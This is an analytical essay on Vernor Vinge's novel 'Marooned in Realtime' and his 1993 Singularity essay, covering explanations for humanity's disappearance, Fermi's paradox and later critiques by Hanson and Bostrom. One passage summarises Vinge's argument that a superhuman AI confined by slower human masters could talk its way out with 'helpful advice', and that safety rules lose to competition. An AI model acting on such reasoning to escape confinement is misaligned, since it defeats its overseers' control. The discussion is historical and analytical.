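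The reasons Raulerson reports for eliminating the other theories are mostly matters of temperament. The alien theory is too paranoid and pessimistic for Vinge's taste, ecological collapse is "tree-hugging nonsense", and humans are too resourceful for a nuclear war to finish them. None of these is evidence about the 23rd century. Vinge also influences the reader through his choice of spokesmen, which has no bearing on whether their theories are right. A murderer believes the alien theory, and a woman who dislikes people and is looking forward to the colony's death believes the ecological one, while Lu, who argues for the singularity, saves everyone.

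Raines's view is a more serious challenge to the argument than her personality suggests, because she starts from the same exponential curve as Lu. She thinks growth continued until it destroyed what supported it, while Lu thinks it continued until people outgrew human life. The curve alone isn't enough to show who is right, since both explanations predict apparent success followed by an abrupt end. Lu's explanation also requires that people became intelligent enough to solve the problems growth created, which the headbands make likely but don't prove.

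Acceleration doesn't imply departure either. Even if everyone on Earth became superhuman, some or all of them might have stayed, or they might have left a caretaker. And some people would surely have refused the change, yet no community of refusers turns up in the ruins. The theory's defenders can reply that nobody can predict what such minds would do. But then the theory doesn't predict an empty planet. It is equally compatible with a crowded planet or one covered in craters, so finding the planet empty gives it little support.

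None of the survivors can say what happened either, because they all left before it did. Lu was on her way to another star. The Korolevs left at about the same time, and Blumenthal, who saw more of the 23rd century than they did, also left before the end. Anyone still present at the disappearance would have disappeared too. Lu and Blumenthal can describe how fast things were changing in their last years at home, but they have to extrapolate the rest, past the point where Lu's side says extrapolation fails.

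Readers disagree about what happened to humanity. Walton says that everyone vanished in a Singularity, and SF Encyclopedia describes an Earth that an evolving humanity has left behind. *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* says that Vinge seems to favour this hypothesis but never states it outright. BigEnk's (2025) reader's review, *Marooned in Realtime*, says that the cause might be war, aliens or a singularity and that "no one is sure". That is true of the survivors as a group, and *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* is probably right about Vinge. Raulerson's "logically" is too strong. The singularity is the best of the explanations offered, mainly because it builds on changes that the survivors saw for themselves, while Chanson's explanation requires an enemy nobody has ever met.

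### The other missing civilisations

In nine thousand years of exploration, Lu found the remains of two long-gone alien civilisations, but no proof of what had ended either. Brierson finds a picture in her files of what look like ruins on a planet under a huge red sun. Lu also learned that intelligence is extraordinarily rare. When Raines hopes that Earth will evolve another thinking species, she says the sun will more likely become a red giant first.

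This connects the novel to Fermi's paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of other civilisations in a galaxy old and large enough to have produced many. Asked in Wired's *Singular Visionary* whether there was evidence of a coming singularity, Vinge said that it "may explain Fermi's paradox". If every technological species soon turns into something unrecognisable, the galaxy will look empty however many such species arise. Humanity's disappearance would then be the normal end of a civilisation, and Lu's two ruins would be earlier cases.

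Two cases are very few, and they fit the other theories just as well. An exterminator roaming the galaxy would leave ruins, and so would a general tendency for industrial societies to exhaust their planets. Lu's discovery that intelligence hardly ever evolves also removes much of the puzzle, since the sky would then be quiet even without singularities. The singularity explanation must also hold for practically every species, because one superhuman civilisation that stayed and built something large enough to see would contradict it.

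### Is leaving out the event an evasion?

Campbell's objection to superhuman characters rules out telling the missing scene from the inside. Vinge responds honestly by setting the story among people who missed the event. This also lets him describe the lead-up to it in some detail, through the equipment and changing interests of people who left at different dates.

But the objection covers only the reasons for leaving. An ordinary person in 2265 could still have noticed whether the cities emptied overnight or over ten years, and whether there was any fighting in Los Angeles. The detective plot better explains why Vinge includes no such witness, since one would have settled the argument between Chanson and Lu.

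## How much of the 1993 essay is already in the novels?

In *Marooned in Realtime*, characters who missed the Singularity make the case for it. Seven years later, Vinge made the case himself in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which began as a paper for VISION-21, a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored on 30 and 31 March 1993. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Readers of the novels would have recognised the central idea, but would have been less prepared for how fast he now thought it would happen, or how badly it might go.

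### The argument of the essay

Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might "wake up" with more than human intelligence. A large computer network and its users might together do the same. People might become so closely linked to their computers that they counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. The first three routes depend largely on better computer hardware, and Vinge based his forecast mostly on its steady improvement. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

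Vinge expected runaway progress because better minds speed up trial and error. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection, which has to test each change in the real world. Humans can test ideas in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran these simulations much faster still would be as far beyond humans as humans are beyond animals. They could also build even more intelligent minds in even less time. He thought the start of this process might surprise even the researchers responsible, and imagined one protesting that they were "just tweaking some parameters".

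Vinge did consider how he might be wrong. At a workshop in 1992, most participants put hardware as powerful as a human brain ten to forty years away. A few suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, in which case the computers of the time could be ten billion times too weak to match a brain. Vinge wrote that hardware progress would then start to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate chip design. Nothing would ever "wake up", though the world would have some very powerful signal processing.

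But if the Singularity can happen, he argued, nobody can prevent it. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a government that forbids one ensures that somebody else gets it first. Eric Drexler, a theorist of nanotechnology, had proposed confining superhuman machines so that people could examine their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Within a few years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could surely offer some "helpful advice" that would let the prisoner escape. (Three years for the prisoner would be about a minute and a half for the masters.) Vinge was equally skeptical of building rules into the machine, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, and competitors would choose the version without them.

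The prisoner has only "weak superhumanity", Vinge's term for a human-level mind running very fast. Strong superhumanity would be a better kind of mind, though he admitted it was hard to say what that would be like. To suggest the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever reach a human insight. He guessed that strongly superhuman minds would exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, and could copy and merge parts of themselves. He doubted that our ideas of good and evil would fit such a world, because they are based on separate minds that change little.

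Much of the rest is about intelligence amplification, which Vinge thought was probably easier than pure artificial intelligence, since improving a working mind should be simpler than finding out what a mind is and then building one. Even in 1993, he wrote, a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. He suggested projects that an ordinary computer science department could start, such as tools that let an artist and a machine work together, and more speculative ones, such as growing an animal embryo's brain around a high-bandwidth connection. He had hoped that amplification would also be safer, but he thought amplified individuals would make "a rather sinister elite", with millions of years of deadly competition behind them, and that a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder.

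### What was already in the fiction

The closest match is the definition of the Singularity, which is nearly the same sentence in both. Stewart Brand (1999), in *The Singularity*, a chapter of *The Clock of the Long Now*, quotes the novel's version as "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". In the 1993 essay, Vinge calls the Singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". His revision for the magazine *Whole Earth Review* later that year has "our old models", which is slightly closer to the novel's wording.

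The character in the novel adds that the new models are beyond our intelligence, and Vinge kept that idea too, in a different part of the essay. He and the character also reason the same way, treating intelligence as the source of all other progress, so that once people can increase it, they can no longer learn much from past trends.

The novels also contain many people joined to computers. Wili has his link to the rebels' machines, and the high-techs wear headbands. The essay proposes developing an interface that doesn't tie its user to one spot, which describes a headband fairly well. It also proposes letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments. Vinge noted that programs could already beat almost everyone, but hardly anybody had asked how a human might use that power to play even better. He had imagined the answer nine years earlier in *The Peace War*, where the characters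 treat "symbiotic" chess as normal.

Lu seems to be an early version of an idea near the end of the essay. Vinge wrote that a mind that never grows cannot live forever, because after a few thousand years it would resemble "a repeating tape loop" more than a person. Nine thousand years, mostly alone, have damaged Lu, but she recovers, which is a happier outcome than the essay suggests.

Prohibition also fails in the fiction, but for a different reason. The Peace Authority rules the world and has no rival government to race against, so the competition that drives Vinge's argument in the essay is largely missing. The Authority falls because its ban is badly chosen, controlling energy and biology but leaving small processors alone. The real forerunner of the essay's argument is "Bookworm, Run!", whose general gives up on suppression as soon as he hears of the Soviet dog.

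### Sooner, faster and more dangerous

The most obvious difference is the date. People vanish in the 23rd century in *Marooned in Realtime*, while the essay's predicted range ends in 2030. But the novel has an afterword, which Brand dates to 1985 and Author Wars' *Afterword (Marooned in Realtime)* lists under 1986, the year of the first hardcover. According to Brand, Vinge predicted there that the Singularity would happen in real life, within his readers' lifetimes. So the late date belongs to the story, in which war and plague have set everyone back. The essay's forecast agrees with the afterword's and is more precise.

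The difference in speed matters more and is easier to miss. In the novel, the change takes roughly a century, long enough for travellers to leave at different stages and compare equipment afterwards. In the essay, Vinge wonders what the world will be like "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the first superhuman mind arrives. At that speed, a plot that depends on people leaving a few years apart would hardly work.

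The cause of the Singularity also changes, though less than it first appears. The novel's argument relies on enhanced humans, while the essay lists conscious computers first. Vinge also called intelligence amplification the easier route, so the two were still compatible in 1993. They had moved apart by September 1998, when Vinge ranked the possibilities by likelihood in a message, warning that betting on them was foolish. He put a very sudden takeoff from many small, distributed systems first. His second was no Singularity at all, because people never learn to manage complex software. Intelligence amplification, the route in his own novel, tied for third.

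The vanished people in Marooned in Realtime may be happy, and the survivors who believe in the Singularity refuse to call it an extinction. Vinge is much grimmer in the essay, where he lists the physical extinction of the human race as one possibility and adds that it may not be the scariest. He asks readers to consider how humans treat animals. A superhuman world would still have uses for human-level minds, perhaps as components of larger ones, and some of them might have a single-minded dedication that we would treat as mental illness.

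In the 1993 essay, Vinge also describes a best case in which humans become their own successors and anyone who prefers to stay unaltered is treated well, perhaps even allowed to feel like the master of godlike slaves. Nobody in the empty world of *Marooned in Realtime* seems to have stayed behind unaltered. By 1993 Vinge was at least asking what would happen to such people, a question the novel's believers in the Singularity don't really answer.

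In one odd passage of the essay, Vinge seems to envy his characters. He writes that, for all his optimism about technology, he would sometimes feel more comfortable looking back on the singularity from a thousand years later than looking ahead to it from twenty years before. In Marooned in Realtime, Brierson looks back on it from fifty million years later.

### Did one lead to the other?

Vinge's own list of sources suggests that he did not think of the essay as growing out of the novels. Its thirty entries include a good deal of fiction and three pieces of his own, "Bookworm, Run!", "True Names" and the *Omni* column, but neither *The Peace War* nor *Marooned in Realtime*. Several times he cites other writers where he could naturally have mentioned the novels. He cites *Dune* for stories of laws against thinking machines, Olaf Stapledon for stories set millions of years ahead, and a Larry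 Niven story for the horror of an unchanging immortal mind. The list he prepared for the magazine version also includes his own three pieces and omits the novels.

This isn't strong evidence that the novels were unimportant to him. He cites "True Names" only for a small point, the possibility of an artificial mind that runs very slowly. He could cite the column for the general idea, and it came before both books. He may also have been modest, or reluctant to offer a NASA audience the plot of a detective novel as support.

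Brand's headnote to Vinge's essay gives the evidence on the other side. Brand, who founded the *Whole Earth Catalog* and guest-edited the Summer 1993 issue of its successor, *Whole Earth Review*, writes that the idea "has haunted me since I first read of it" in *Marooned in Realtime*. He invited Vinge to write about his current views for the summer issue, and Vinge replied that he had just presented a paper on the subject. Vinge revised the paper, and it came out in the winter.

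Brand's headnote strongly suggests that the novel was his reason for the invitation, though he never quite says so. The novel therefore helped the essay reach many more readers, but it cannot have led Brand to commission the essay, which already existed. The contents page of Whole Earth Review (1993) shows how closely the editors connected the two, with the essay starting on page 88 and a review of *Across Realtime*, the volume containing both novels, on page 95.

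Later writers credit different works. MIT Technology Review's *Vinge's Singular Vision* traces the idea of a spike of change that leaves humanity unrecognisable to the two novels. SF Encyclopedia credits the 1993 paper with putting forward the concept. The column came before both the novels and the paper, but each account is right about where many people encountered the idea.

### How unknowable is it?

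The claim that the essay and the novel share most closely is also the one readers attacked hardest. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to criticise the idea. Thirteen sent comments, Vinge responded, and an open discussion followed on the Extropians email list, a forum for people interested in radical technological change (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*).

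Hanson's own comment criticized Vinge's goldfish analogy. Goldfish fail to understand us, he argued, because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Humans have general language and sciences that study minds, and they can work in groups that understand things no single member does. A mind much better than ours might use concepts we lack, but Hanson saw little reason to think that nobody could explain them to us.

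The philosopher Nick Bostrom added a practical difficulty. Calling the future unknowable means claiming both that we lack knowledge of it and that we could never get any. If so, nobody would have a reason to steer towards a good Singularity, because nobody could tell which present actions would help. This is awkward for Vinge, who writes in the essay that people are free to set the initial conditions and can make things happen in less harmful ways. He compares this to starting an avalanche, and concedes that the right nudge may not be clear. But his advice is useful only if some nudges are better than others and people have some way of telling which.

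Vinge softened his position. By 7 September Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally, though Vinge still liked the word. Later that month Vinge restated his claim, saying that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He said he enjoyed speculating about what would follow, though he usually admitted first that he had no business doing so. Hanson then complained that little was left to debate, because Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

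That is a little harsh, since "less understandable" is still more informative than "big", but the phrase does leave room for partial knowledge. In the same discussion, Hal Finney (1998) suggested that we might predict some of what superhuman minds do, just as ants can predict some of what humans do.

The weaker claim, that people can predict a few things about superhuman minds, causes trouble for *Marooned in Realtime* because it lets readers ask whether such minds would really leave Earth. If nobody could predict anything about these minds, an empty Earth would be no more surprising than any other outcome. Bostrom thought they would probably spread through space at a large fraction of the speed of light, and he rejected Vinge's use of the Singularity to explain why we have found no sign of aliens. On his view, Lu should have noticed something during nine thousand years of exploring.

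### Futures without it

Vinge returned to the possibility of failure in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), a talk he gave on 15 February 2007 for the Seminars about Long-Term Thinking. He still called the Singularity the most likely outcome for the near future, short of catastrophe, and said that events beyond it were as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm". But he thought a good science fiction writer should consider the alternatives.

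Vinge thought software was the most plausible reason the Singularity might not happen. In this scenario, ever larger software projects collapse, buyers stop wanting faster hardware that nobody can use, and manufacturers slow down even though physics would allow further improvement. He called this the Age of Failed Dreams, and pictured nerds in old people's homes in 2040, asking where the Singularity was.

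Vinge sketched three long futures that might follow. In one, nuclear powers return to threatening each other with destruction, and eventually somebody carries out the threat. In another, a Golden Age, population falls peacefully and everyone becomes well off. He called the third the Wheel of Time, in which disasters repeatedly knock civilisation down and it recovers. He feared that this was much more plausible than the Golden Age. It is also the future that most resembles *The Peace War*, where people rebuild among the remains of an earlier world.

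Readers of the novels would also recognize his remedies. He wanted self-sufficient settlements in space, so that one disaster could not kill everybody, and research into extending life, because people who expect to be alive in five hundred years will plan that far ahead. The Korolevs, who spend fifty million years collecting enough people to start again, take the same outlook to an extreme.

### The forecast in late 2026

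Vinge's window has about four years left, and the Singularity has not happened by the standard of his 2007 talk, which requires minds that surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension. He said that a levelling-off in hardware would be a sign of failure, but computers kept getting much more powerful after the early 2000s. His claim that competition defeats restraint is harder to judge because it has no deadline. Refuting it would take a ban that every serious competitor kept for long enough to show that they could resist the advantage of breaking it. A pause by one company or country would not be enough, because he expected somebody else to go ahead in the meantime.
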